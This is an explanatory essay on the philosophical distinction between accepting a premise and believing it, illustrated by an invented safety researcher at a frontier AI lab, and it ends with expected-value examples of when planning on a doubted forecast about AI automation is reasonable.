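# Accepting an organization's working assumptions versus believing them

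## What does it mean to work from a premise without believing it?

A defence lawyer can believe that her client is guilty and still argue in court from the premise that he is innocent. She picks witnesses, plans her questions and looks for other explanations of the evidence as if he were innocent, because that is her job. The usual justification, as in *Defending Guilty People*, is that judge and jury would serve no purpose if lawyers fitted the defence to their own opinion of the client. Her own opinion does not change. In an example from the philosopher Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, the lawyer may treat his innocence as given in the courtroom and stop doing so at brunch with her friends.

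Philosophers call what the lawyer does with her premise *acceptance*, and they distinguish it from belief. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman developed the best-known versions of the distinction around 1990. Others have applied it to scientists who build on a theory they do not think is literally true, and to churchgoers who live by doctrines they cannot feel sure of. Acceptance is also an ordinary part of working life, as when an accountant bases next year's budget on a sales forecast she privately thinks is too optimistic.

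The companies that build the most advanced AI systems base their plans on much larger premises: that the technology could do enormous harm, that others will build it anyway, and that it will arrive soon. Their employees work from these premises every day, but it is harder to say how many believe them.

### One researcher and six terms

In an invented example, a researcher named Ruth works at such a company, on a team that studies how to keep AI systems safe. As of December 2026, the team plans on the premise that AI will automate AI research within two years. "Automate" is used here in the sense given by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Ruth thinks there is about a 30% chance that this will happen in time.

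Her doubt is reasonable, though many informed people do not share it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the point will likely come in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026). But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. A careful person could read all of this and assign a probability of 0.3 or 0.8.

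*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes **belief** as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". Belief responds mainly to evidence, and people do not choose their beliefs but find themselves with them, as Alston puts it in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. If Ruth's manager offered her a bonus for believing the two-year premise by Friday, she could not earn it. She could only read the persuasive forecasts and see whether they convinced her. People also keep their beliefs from one setting to the next. Soter notes that it would be very strange to believe on Tuesdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun and not to believe it on Thursdays.

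According to Alston, someone who believes a claim tends to say yes when asked whether it is true, draw conclusions from it, and feel surprised on learning that it is false. Ruth fits this description poorly. Over dinner she would answer "probably not", and she would not be surprised if human researchers were still indispensable at the end of 2028.

**Credence** is how likely a person thinks something is, as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The standard way to measure it is with a bet. If Ruth's credence in the two-year premise is 0.3, she should pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the premise comes true and nothing otherwise.

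The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a case against treating belief as credence above some line. Someone may have a credence of 0.9999 that their ticket in a fair lottery will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet flatly believe that their son is at school with a much lower credence. So although nobody would say that Ruth believes the two-year premise at 0.3, her remaining 0.7 does not show that she believes it is false. She may simply think the question is open. "She doesn't believe it" covers both conditions, but working from a premise she believes is false is quite different from working from one she considers an open question.

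**Acceptance**, in a definition that closely follows Cohen's, is adopting a proposition as a premise for deciding what to do or think, whether or not one believes it. Ruth accepted the two-year premise when her team chose its projects. She dropped a three-year study because, on that premise, its results would come too late to matter, and she began designing safety tests that an AI system could run without her. She would have kept the study if she had relied on her own forecast.

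Unlike her belief, Ruth's acceptance of the premise was a decision, and it applies to only some of her reasoning. When she considers a twenty-five-year mortgage, which she can repay only if someone keeps paying her to do research, she reasons from 0.3 and not from the team's premise. The task, role or setting in which a person uses an accepted premise is its *context of acceptance*. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, built his account around the idea that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it matters just as much.

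A person can accept a premise and also believe it. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's has a credence of 0.9 in the same premise, so he both believes it and plans by it. He dropped the same kind of study as Ruth and writes the same kind of tests. Soter points out that a believer and a perfectly successful accepter could reason and act alike in every respect. But the colleague plans this way without effort, whereas Ruth has to watch herself, and she occasionally pencils in a task for 2030 and has to cross it out.

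People also often believe something without accepting it as a premise. Ruth believes the code she wrote this morning is correct, but she will not build on it until the tests pass.

Alston uses "accept" more narrowly. For him, to accept a claim is to regard it as true, even if one does not feel sure of it. A person can adopt a working hypothesis for a limited purpose without regarding it as true, and by Alston's standard Ruth has only a working hypothesis. The broader use, which counts a hypothesis as accepted once it guides decisions, suits workplaces better, since a lab's plans are full of premises that people spend money on without taking a position on whether they are true.

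**Supposition** is trying a claim out for the sake of argument. For example, Ruth's team asks what would break first if AI could automate its research by this Christmas. They fill a whiteboard with answers, then go back to work without changing any budget or deadline. Because supposing something doesn't commit people to acting on it, they can suppose almost anything. Soter can suppose that there are angry elephants outside her apartment and work out what would follow, but she would find it extremely hard to accept this, which would mean planning her day around it.

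**Pretence** is outward show. Ruth would be pretending if she nodded along in planning meetings and typed the two-year date at the top of her documents, but chose her projects for a world in which automation comes in 2040. She isn't pretending, because the premise shapes how she thinks about her work even when nobody is looking. Bratman denies that acceptance is either mere supposition or mere pretence.

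The five terms so far describe what is in a person's mind or, for pretence, what is missing from it. **Assertion** is the public act of stating something as true in a way that invites the hearer to rely on it. Belief and assertion normally go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on many accounts, a person who believes something will typically assert it when conditions favour sincerity, so hearers have good reason to infer the belief from the statement. If Ruth tells a new colleague that AI will automate AI research within two years, he will probably conclude that she believes it. If she tells him instead that the team *plans on* automation within two years, she is still asserting something, but it is something she does believe.

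### Frontier labs and their premises

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The blog post *Two Anthropics* defines the frontier as "the leading edge of general-purpose model capability". The word "lab" is slightly misleading, since these companies sell products on a very large scale and employ salespeople, lawyers and policy staff alongside researchers.

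Such a company bases part of its planning on *risk premises*, or claims about the dangers or the future of AI. Any business plans on guesses, but these are unusually hard to check in time. Google DeepMind's safety researchers describe the difficulty in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They call it an "evidence dilemma" because work on preventing severe harm has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it, so somebody has to adopt a premise to work from.

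Risk premises come in three kinds.

A *danger premise* is a claim about how harmful advanced AI could be. The strongest version is that it could kill everyone. Anthropic makes a milder claim in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It writes that AI might be among the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history". The claim is hedged with "might" and "potentially", and a person could agree with it while thinking human extinction very unlikely.

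A *race premise* is the claim that others will build the technology anyway, so a careful lab does good by staying at the front. Anthropic states its version right after its danger premise, to explain why a company with such fears builds AI at all: "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This combines a forecast about what rivals will do with a judgement that one more careful competitor improves matters. The judgement does not follow from the forecast, since an extra competitor might also speed everyone up.

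A *method premise* is a claim about how AI will develop or how people can make it safe. Shah and colleagues rely on what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps so long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be fast under this premise, because AI might speed up research and make the inputs, and capabilities with them, grow very quickly. The premise excludes a single leap from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. Given continuity, the researchers can test their safety measures on each generation of models, catch mistaken assumptions as they go, and put off preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems. Without it, the first serious failure might come with no warning. Ruth's two-year premise is also a method premise.

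None of these documents separates what the company believes from what it only assumes for its work. Shah and colleagues put continuity under the heading "Background assumptions" and then introduce the whole list as "assumptions and beliefs". In the passage on its race premise, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet", which need not imply belief, since people make bets they expect to lose if the prize is large enough. But later in the same sentence, Anthropic says what it "believes".

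It also matters how a lab words its premise. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about timing but find it *plausible* that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they favour safety measures that developers could quickly add to their current training methods. Ruth could believe a premise worded like that, because she gives automation within two years a three in ten chance, which is high enough for her to call it plausible. But her team plans its calendar on the premise that automation will happen within two years, and she doesn't believe that. Whether she agrees with her team therefore depends on which version of the premise is meant.

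### Why the kinds matter

A person may believe one kind of premise while only accepting, or even rejecting, another. The clearest example is that people can hold the danger premise without the race premise, or the reverse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland takes the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does, but he and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume, as slowly as they could, only if that failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race. Their advice about what a lab should do now is nearly the opposite of Amodei's. Someone else might hold the race premise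 without the danger premise because they want their own country to win.

Ruth cannot do her job without the two-year method premise, because it determines which projects exist. She could go for months without using the race premise, which comes up when a friend asks why she works there. So the way she works is decent evidence that she accepts the method premise, but almost no evidence about her attitude to the race premise.

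Ruth believes the danger premise, which is why she took the job. She accepts the two-year premise for planning but doubts it. She has not made up her mind about the race premise, and little in her work requires her to. If a survey asked whether she agreed with her employer about AI risk, she could honestly choose any of the answers.

### Three questions

The most basic question is whether lab employees believe their employers' premises or only accept them as working assumptions. Watching them work will not settle it, since Ruth and her colleague behave alike. Personal essays and statements employees make when they leave may be better evidence, though people have reasons to shade those too.

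The attitude may also not last. Ruth's credence is 0.3 today. After two years of planning on automation, among people who talk as if it were certain, she may put it at 0.7. New results might justify the increase. If they do not, her move from accepting the premise to believing it is *drift*. She would find this hard to notice, because a belief that came from habit feels much like one that came from evidence.

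People may mislead others when they voice a premise they only accept. The lawyer doesn't seem to, because everyone in the courtroom knows a defence lawyer's job, and no juror takes her speech as a report of her private opinion. Ruth can't rely on that shared understanding. If she tells a conference audience that AI will automate AI research within two years, a student may take this as an expert's honest forecast and choose a career based on it.

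## How do Cohen and Bratman separate acceptance from belief?

Ruth plans by the two-year premise, though she gives it a 30% chance of being true. Cohen and Bratman would both say that she accepts it without believing it, but for different reasons. Cohen starts from what it is like to believe something, and Bratman from how people with little time and many commitments manage to plan. The difference shows up in the case of Ruth's colleague, who plans by the same premise and also believes it.

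### Cohen's policy of premising

Cohen, who taught philosophy at Oxford, set out his account in a 1989 article in *Mind* and expanded it in a 1992 book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. He defines belief as a disposition "normally to feel it true" that something is so when the subject comes up. Alston, who took much of his own account from the book, explains why Cohen needs the word "normally". A man can believe that his passport is in the top drawer and still have no such feeling when his wife asks, because he can't remember at that moment or is preoccupied.

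Cohen describes acceptance as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" a claim. Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, calls this a behavioural commitment, and it works much like other policies. A landlord who resolves never to rent to relatives decides once and then applies the decision to every relative who asks, however fond he is of them. Engel (1998) notes in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* that Cohen also allows acceptance to be tacit, so a person can have such a policy without ever stating it to herself.

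Cohen holds that acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary, and he distinguishes intention from desire in the same way. A smoker can decide to quit, and so intend to, but he can't decide to stop wanting a cigarette.

Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, while a claim is either among one's premises or it isn't. Ruth can be 30% confident that AI will automate AI research in time, but when she plans, she either uses that claim as a premise or doesn't. She could instead plan from the premise that there is a 30% chance of automation within two years. That would lead to a different plan, perhaps with a smaller version of the three-year study alongside the quick tests. But she would still be accepting the new premise outright, because the 30% would be part of the claim and not a measure of how far she accepts it.

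For large plans, the most important difference between acceptance and belief concerns deduction. A set of claims is *closed under deduction* if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Cohen holds that acceptance, unlike belief, is closed in a subjective sense. A person who accepts some premises must also accept whatever she can see follows from them, but she need not accept consequences she has never noticed.

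Suppose Ruth's team schedules a new safety study on the assumptions that the next model will finish training in March, the team will get the computing time it asked for, tests that work on the current model will work on the next one, another team will hand over its data by April, and both new hires will start on time. Ruth gives each assumption a credence of 0.8 and thinks they are independent. She believes each one in the ordinary sense that she would say yes if asked and would be surprised to learn it was false.

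She accepts all five because the schedule needs all five. She can see that together they imply that nothing on the list will go wrong, and that the team will therefore have results in June, so by Cohen's rule she must accept those claims too. But the probability that five independent claims are all true is the product of their probabilities:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Ruth should therefore think there is about a two-in-three chance that something on the list will go wrong. She can believe each premise and doubt that all five are true without making a mistake. An author does the same when she believes every sentence in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains errors. But if Ruth accepted every line of the schedule and rejected the June date at the bottom, she would not have a schedule. She has to drop a premise, add slack (which means accepting weaker premises),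 or accept a date she doesn't believe in.

The figure of 0.33 depends on the premises being independent. If they can fail only together, for instance because of a company-wide delay, the probability that all five hold stays at 0.8. If exactly one of them must fail, that probability is zero. Ruth would need a credence of about 0.96 in each of five independent premises for their joint probability to reach 0.8.

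The same arithmetic applies to a lab's strategy, which combines a premise about danger, a premise about a race and several premises about methods. An employee could believe each premise and still think the strategy probably rests on at least one false one. An interviewer who asked her about the premises one at a time would conclude that she believed in the strategy.

Cohen also uses the distinction to explain self-deception. He thinks a self-deceiver believes one thing and accepts the opposite, and he rejects the description, which Engel takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that the self-deceiver believes both. For instance, a man feels, whenever he is honest about it, that his drinking is out of hand, but he arranges his life on the premise that it isn't. Engel agrees for at least some cases, and he compares the self-deceiver to a defence lawyer, who also reasons from the opposite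 of what she believes. Unlike the self-deceiver, though, the lawyer knows what she is doing and could tell anyone why.

One problem with Cohen's distinction is that only acceptance involves using a claim as a premise, so belief by itself gives a person a feeling and nothing to reason from. A driver who believes that the road is icy would also have to accept it before she could conclude that she should slow down. Alston thinks this goes too far, and he counts readiness to reason from a claim as part of believing it. Cohen could answer that the driver's acceptance is tacit and follows from her belief, since he grants that believing something is often at least a first reason to accept it. But acceptance then seems to add very little to belief in the most ordinary cases.

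### Bratman's adjusted background

Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, approaches acceptance through a theory of planning. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves, so they settle on partial plans early and fill them in as they go. In Bratman's model, an unfinished plan leaves a person with a problem to solve. For example, Ruth has promised to give a talk in September and needs something to present. She looks for options that fit her other plans and what she takes for granted about the world, and if more than one remains, she weighs them.

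The background of a person's planning is what she takes for granted. By default, her beliefs supply it automatically. Someone planning a September talk doesn't have to decide to assume that September will follow August. But Bratman argues that, for a particular piece of planning, a person may add a claim she doesn't believe to this background or leave out one she does. What she takes for granted after those changes is what she accepts in that context.

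To distinguish what a person takes for granted in deliberation from what they believe, Bratman identifies four features of belief. Beliefs don't vary with context, they are shaped mainly by evidence, and we can't normally control them directly. They are also subject to an ideal of integration, under which a person should be able to fit them together into one consistent view of the world.

Ruth's use of the two-year premise fails all four tests. She chose it for the sake of a common calendar, and she uses it only at work. It also clashes with the forecast behind her mortgage, which is fine, but if two of her *beliefs* clashed in this way, she would have to give one up. Sanders (2019) notes in *Commitments of Rationality* that Bratman calls the revision of a belief a "change of mind", which gives a useful test. When Ruth leaves a planning meeting and opens a letter from her bank, she stops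 assuming automation within two years, but she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

All but one of Bratman's own examples are domestic. Paglieri quotes three of them in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*. In the first, someone planning a construction project has to decide whether to do all of it at once or in two parts. Each subcontractor can give only a range of prices. To be careful, the planner assumes that every price will be at the top of its range and checks whether there would be enough money.

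Suppose four subcontractors each quote between £20,000 and £30,000, and the builder has £110,000. She plans on the top prices, which total £120,000, so she splits the project. But if she were offered a prize for the closest guess at the final bill, she would say something nearer £100,000, because that is what she believes it will cost.

In the second example, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime. The evidence against him is strong, but he insists he is innocent. Loyalty may make it reasonable to take his innocence for granted when deciding whom to invite to a dinner party, though it would not when serving on a jury. In the third, a soldier in a war zone writes a letter in the morning saying he doubts he will live through the day. He then plans his daily tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to carry it out, since he could hardly plan it otherwise.

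Ruth's case is closest to another group Bratman discusses, in which people accept something in order to cooperate. He also includes cases in which people accept a claim just to simplify their reasoning, but according to Paglieri, he concedes that these don't settle whether acceptance is distinct from belief. A simplifying premise may be so close to what the person believes that nothing separates the two.

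### Ruth and her colleague

Soter states the difference between the two accounts most clearly. For Cohen, a person accepts whatever she uses as a premise in practical reasoning, whether or not she also believes it. For Bratman, it matters whether the premise is a belief. People rely on their beliefs by default, and Bratman uses acceptance to explain cases where someone intervenes on that default. Soter sides with Bratman and reserves the word "accept" for people who reason from something other than what they believe. Bratman doesn't go quite that far, since the adjusted background a person reasons from can still include most of what she believes.

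On Cohen's account, Ruth and her colleague have the same policy of reasoning from the two-year premise when they plan, but they differ in what they feel when someone asks whether it is true. On Bratman's account, the colleague has done nothing special, because the premise was already in his background, while Ruth has had to put it there. Soter's account of the psychology builds on the idea that this takes work.

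Suppose a new result convinces everyone on the team that automation is at least four years away. The colleague's plans will start to change along with his belief. Ruth's credence falls from 0.3 to something smaller, but her plans were never based on it, so she will keep planning by the two-year date until she or the team decides to stop. Bratman's account handles this difference more naturally. On Cohen's, the colleague would also have a policy to cancel, which seems odd when he has simply learned that he was wrong.

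Cohen's sense has a practical advantage, though, for studying a whole workforce. An outsider can establish from Ruth's project documents that she accepts the premise in his sense, then ask separately whether she believes it. To know whether she had departed from her beliefs, the outsider would first need to know her forecast, which is hard to find out.

The two also give different weight to context. In the 1989 article, Cohen defined acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise "in some or all contexts". So if Ruth made herself use the two-year premise for everything, including her mortgage, and still thought it unlikely, Cohen's definition would fit her. Bratman could no longer argue that she doesn't believe the premise because she uses it in some settings and not others. He would have to rely on the other marks of belief, and argue that she adopted the premise by choice and without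 regard to the evidence.

Other philosophers use "acceptance" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, it is usually a technical notion, and accounts of it differ radically. For Bas van Fraassen, a physicist who accepts a scientific theory believes that it is right about everything observable and commits herself to a research programme built on it, but she need not believe its claims about unobservable things such as electrons. Robert Stalnaker uses the word for a broad family of attitudes that involve treating a claim as true in some way, including belief, assuming and presupposing. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, also use "accepting" broadly, counting even imagining something as a way of accepting it. Frankish stays close to Cohen but goes further, arguing that a whole level of mental activity consists in forming and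 carrying out policies of premising.

Stalnaker treats belief as one kind of acceptance, so in his sense "Ruth accepts the premise but doesn't believe it" means that she accepts it in some other way. Cohen treats acceptance and belief as different things, neither a kind of the other, so in his sense the sentence means that she has the first without the second.

### Does the distinction reduce to beliefs and goals?

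Paglieri thinks that Bratman's examples can be explained without a special attitude of acceptance. On his account, the builder thinks it unlikely but possible that costs will reach the top of the range. She believes that she would be in deep financial trouble if they did, and she wants to avoid that. Those beliefs and that desire are enough to explain her caution, and he finds it unnatural to add that she "accepts" that the costs will be that high. Similarly, someone who clutches her bag in a rough neighbourhood thinks that a passer-by might be a thief and wants to keep her bag, but she doesn't accept that every passer-by is a thief.

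The invented figures show how much this explanation can account for. Suppose the builder puts the chance of running out of money at 10%, the cost of running out halfway at £60,000, and the extra cost of splitting the project at £4,000. Doing it all at once carries an expected loss of 0.1 × £60,000, or £6,000. That is more than £4,000, so she should split the project. She reached the same decision by assuming the top prices, but this calculation uses no premise she disbelieves.

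One reply is that she did no such calculation; she just added up four numbers and compared the total with her bank balance. Engel reports that philosophers who object to treating all reasoning as a matter of probabilities make a related complaint, that the sums would soon become too complicated for anyone to carry out. Bratman's planners adopt plans and premises because they can't work everything out afresh. But Paglieri can answer that the beliefs and wishes in his explanation are rough, and that a person can be afraid of going broke without putting a number on it.

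The case of the accused friend is harder for Paglieri. He says that the host's opinion about the friend's guilt can be the same at the dinner table and in the jury room, and that only the motive changes, from loyalty to getting at the truth. Bratman would agree that the opinion is the same. But the host also has to decide whether to seat the friend next to the neighbour's teenage daughter, and whether to ask him to lock up at the end of the evening. Loyalty settles these questions only once the host reasons from the premise that the friend is innocent. A reduction that leaves out this premise explains why the host is willing to invite the friend, but explains little about the host's later decisions.

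The same goes for Ruth. Paglieri could say that she believes automation within two years is unlikely and wants to fit in with her team, which explains why she goes along with the team's plan. But she also makes dozens of smaller decisions that the plan doesn't mention, such as which tests to write first, by asking what would make sense if automation were two years off. If her goal is "to plan as though automation were two years off", it already contains the policy Cohen described, and Paglieri has moved acceptance into the list of goals without changing its role.

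Paglieri keeps the idea of acceptance and defines it as a *conditional disposition*, a readiness to act on a claim, or to believe it, when some condition holds. The host is disposed to treat the friend as innocent on social occasions. This disposition is stable, and only the occasions for using it vary. On this view, to believe something is to be ready to act on it unconditionally. He challenges his readers to produce a case of acceptance that is neither conditional in this way nor reducible to belief.

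Alston may already have such a case. He describes a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will and accepts that people have it, in the strong sense that their choices are not determined in advance. She announces this as her position, defends it and draws conclusions from it, whatever the setting or purpose. But the opposing arguments trouble her too much for it to seem clear to her in the way it seems clear that she is sitting at a desk. Paglieri could reply that she believes it with moderate confidence, which would be fair on a broad use of "belief". Ruth's case would be harder to redescribe this way if she also used the two-year premise at the bank and still thought it would probably turn out false.

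Whether people act on a belief also depends on conditions. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) gives the example of Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. If he is stingy, he won't offer a thirsty guest any and may even deny having it. Paglieri's account requires a believer to be ready to act on a belief "no matter what". Joe isn't ready to do that, but he still believes that there is beer in his fridge.

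Engel's criticism is milder. He keeps the distinction but argues that acceptance depends on belief more than Cohen and Bratman allow. He cites Kant's example of a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing the disease and settles on consumption as his best guess. The doctor wouldn't have chosen that premise if he had thought consumption very improbable. Even the lawyer, Engel says, has to adopt the premise of innocence only because she believes her client is guilty. Engel seems right about how acceptances arise, but that doesn't make them beliefs. Ruth's decision to buy home insurance also depends on how likely she thinks a fire is, and it still isn't an opinion about fires.

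Even if Paglieri is right that "acceptance" is only shorthand for a combination of beliefs and goals, Ruth would still give the two-year premise a probability of 0.3 and plan by it, and her colleague would still give it 0.9. It would make just as much sense to ask which employees believe the premises they plan by.

### Could Ruth believe it only at work?

Several philosophers also reject Bratman's claim that belief does not vary with context. If they are right, perhaps Ruth believes the two-year premise at the office and disbelieves it at home, and there is no need for a separate attitude of acceptance.

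David Lewis gave the best-known example in 1982, from his own life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, which guided him on different occasions and which he had never brought together. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby lists Lewis, Stalnaker and Davidson among the defenders of some version of this idea, and objects that in the cases where philosophers usually invoke fragments, the word doesn't refer to anything psychological. If Norby is right, "a fragment of Lewis believed it" only restates that Lewis sometimes acted one way and sometimes another.

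Even if fragmented belief exists, it would not turn Ruth's acceptance into belief. Soter points out that defenders of fragmented belief don't seem to think anyone controls the variation. Lewis didn't choose to think of the railway as running north to south, and once he compared his three beliefs, he had to give up at least one. Ruth has compared her forecast with her team's premise many times and keeps both, because only the forecast is her answer to whether the premise is true.

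That suggests a way to tell the two conditions apart. If someone asked Ruth for her honest odds on automation within two years, she would say 30% both in a planning meeting and over dinner. A colleague with fragmented beliefs might sincerely say 80% in the meeting and 30% at dinner, and be surprised to hear the two answers together. A survey would record him as a believer if he answered it at work but not if he answered it at home.

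Clarke's view in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* is harder to set aside. Clarke argues that belief depends on which possibilities a person is considering, so the same state of mind can count as believing something in one context and not in another. If nobody in a planning meeting mentions slow progress, some of those present may not be considering it, and on Clarke's view they could count as believing the two-year premise while the meeting lasts. This probably doesn't apply to Ruth, who is deliberately leaving slow progress out of the plan and so has it in mind. But the distinction between accepting and believing would be much less stable for someone who had stopped thinking about the alternatives.

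Kim goes further in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, arguing that people construct the beliefs they deliberate with case by case. He distinguishes these beliefs from a stable set of background attitudes. This looks quite close to Bratman's picture under other names, since Ruth still has some attitudes that she uses for the task at hand and others that stay the same when she goes home.

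The remaining difficulty is that belief may have no sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype made up of many dispositions to behave in certain ways, have certain experiences, such as surprise, and draw certain conclusions. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Someone who has most of them believes and someone who has none doesn't, but for some people in between, neither description is quite right.

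*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the example of Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he will need another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway, remembers the email when he sees it, and does the same the day after. He also forgets to leave extra time and doesn't notice that the new route would take him past the dry cleaner's. Does he believe that the bridge is closed? He would say so if asked, but he keeps failing to act on the information.

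Ruth is nearly Ben's opposite. She uses the two-year premise all day but would say that it is probably false. Counting her matching dispositions might also put her somewhere in the middle, but the explanation for each disposition matters too. Schwitzgebel doesn't hold Joe's silence about his beer against him, because Joe's stinginess explains it. The same reasoning should apply in reverse to Ruth. Her policy explains why she acts as a believer would, so her conduct at work is weak evidence that she believes the premise. Her bets and her lack of surprise clearly suggest that she doesn't.

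Another researcher on her team might be harder to classify. He has planned by the premise for a year but has never made a forecast of his own. Asked whether he believes it, he says "probably, yes" at the office but hesitates when his sister asks him at home. He would be a little surprised whether automation came on time or not. He has put off learning a programming language because he expects AI to make it useless, yet he still pays into a pension on the assumption of a thirty-year career. He accepts the premise in Cohen's sense, since he plans by it. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether he believes it, and if he had to choose one on a questionnaire, his choice could easily depend on the wording of the question.

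## When is it reasonable to work from a premise one doubts?

Ruth plans her work around a date that she thinks AI will probably miss. This might look like bad planning to a friend outside the company, since someone who thinks an event is 30% likely would normally prepare for it not to happen. Whether the friend is right depends on what the team gains from sharing a premise and how bad each mistake would be.

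Paglieri lists Bratman's reasons for accepting a claim one doubts, and three of them apply to almost any team. Accepting the claim can simplify people's reasoning, let them work together, or protect them from the more serious of two mistakes.

### Sharing a premise

Simplicity is the most modest of these reasons. Ruth gives automation a 30% chance of happening within two years and spreads the remaining probability over later years and "never". If her team can take on or leave out each of five projects, it has 32 possible programmes of work. Comparing them under four dates takes 128 assessments, instead of the 32 needed for a single date.

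Coordination is a stronger reason. In *Administrative Behavior*, Herbert Simon (1997) imagines ten people who set out to build a boat. If each follows a private plan, the boat will probably not be very seaworthy. They would do better to agree on one design, even a mediocre one. Similarly, Ruth's tests need a computing platform that another engineer is building. If Ruth works towards 2028 and the engineer towards 2035, the tests will have nothing to run on, even if 2035 is the better forecast.

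But ten boatbuilders can also agree on a design that sinks. The need to coordinate gives a team a reason to share a premise, but the team needs other reasons to choose a particular one.

Simon says that people assemble a decision from *decision premises*, the facts and values that go into it. A company launching a product might take one premise from its engineers, another from its marketing staff and another from its lawyers. In his view, much of an organization's work is supplying its members with premises. Ruth gets her date, budget and goal from others, and adds what she knows about testing AI systems. Simon prefers this description to saying that employees play a role, because a role suggests a script, and someone given only premises still has to work out what to do with them.

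He also asks why employees go along with premises they did not choose. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) writes that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide him, "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits". That fits Ruth, who has considered the two-year premise and thinks it is probably false. In the book, the subordinate goes along *without independently examining* the merits, which better fits a colleague who has never asked whether the date is right.

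In either case the subordinate complies only within limits. Simon calls the range of decisions that an employee will let others make the "zone of acceptance" or "area of acceptance", and expects disobedience outside it. He thinks shared purpose, habit and leadership affect its size at least as much as threats of punishment do. Simon is describing the acceptance of a decision, whereas Cohen and Bratman are describing the acceptance of a claim, but the two overlap when the decision is about what to assume.

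In Amazon's 2016 letter to shareholders, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, founder Jeff Bezos recommends that people "disagree and commit", which means going along with a decision while openly disagreeing with it. He describes a team that wanted to make a show for Amazon Studios. Bezos told them that he doubted it would be interesting enough, that it would be complicated to produce, and that the business terms weren't very good. The team still wanted to go ahead, so he wrote back that he disagreed but was committing anyway, and that he hoped it would become the most watched thing they had ever made.

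In this report's terms, Bezos kept his low opinion of the show and began to work from the premise that it was worth making. He argues that this is faster, because the team would have needed much longer to convince him than to get his commitment. He distinguishes it from privately deciding that the team is wrong and not worth arguing with. The person who commits has to say what they think, and the others have to get a chance to weigh it.

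Bezos's example is an easy one, though, because a bad show costs a limited amount of money and, as the boss, he could disagree without worrying about his next performance review. He mentions the team's Emmys and Oscars, which are a good reason to trust them, but doesn't say how this show turned out.

### Two decisions at a credence of 0.3

Suppose Ruth's team has to decide whether to prepare safeguards for AI systems that can do research on their own. The loss from preparing is 10, in whatever unit the company uses to compare losses. This includes what the team gives up, such as the three-year study that Ruth dropped. If such systems arrive within two years and the team isn't ready, the damage is 100. If they don't arrive by then, being unready does no damage.

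Let *p* be Ruth's credence in the two-year premise. Preparing costs 10 whatever happens, and not preparing has an expected cost of 100*p*. So it pays to prepare when

100*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.1

At a credence of 0.3, not preparing has an expected loss of 30. Ruth should therefore prepare, although she thinks the team probably won't need to have the safeguards ready in time. People buy fire insurance for the same reason.

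The lab's leaders are also deciding whether to speed up the training of their next model. Suppose this gains 10 if automation is coming within two years, because the lab will have a very capable system to study before its rivals do. If automation is further away, it loses 40, because the lab will have cut its safety work short for nothing and pushed its rivals to hurry too. The expected gain is

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

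which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. At 0.3 it is −25.

| Credence in the two-year premise | Expected gain from preparing safeguards | Expected gain from speeding up training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −37.5 |
| 0.3 (Ruth) | +20 | −25 |
| 0.5 | +40 | −15 |
| 0.9 (her colleague) | +80 | +5 |

Ruth should accept the premise for the first decision but not the second, and her colleague should accept it for both. Anyone whose credence lies between 0.1 and 0.8 should decide as Ruth does, so two people with credences of 0.15 and 0.75 could disagree about AI progress and still vote the same way on both questions.

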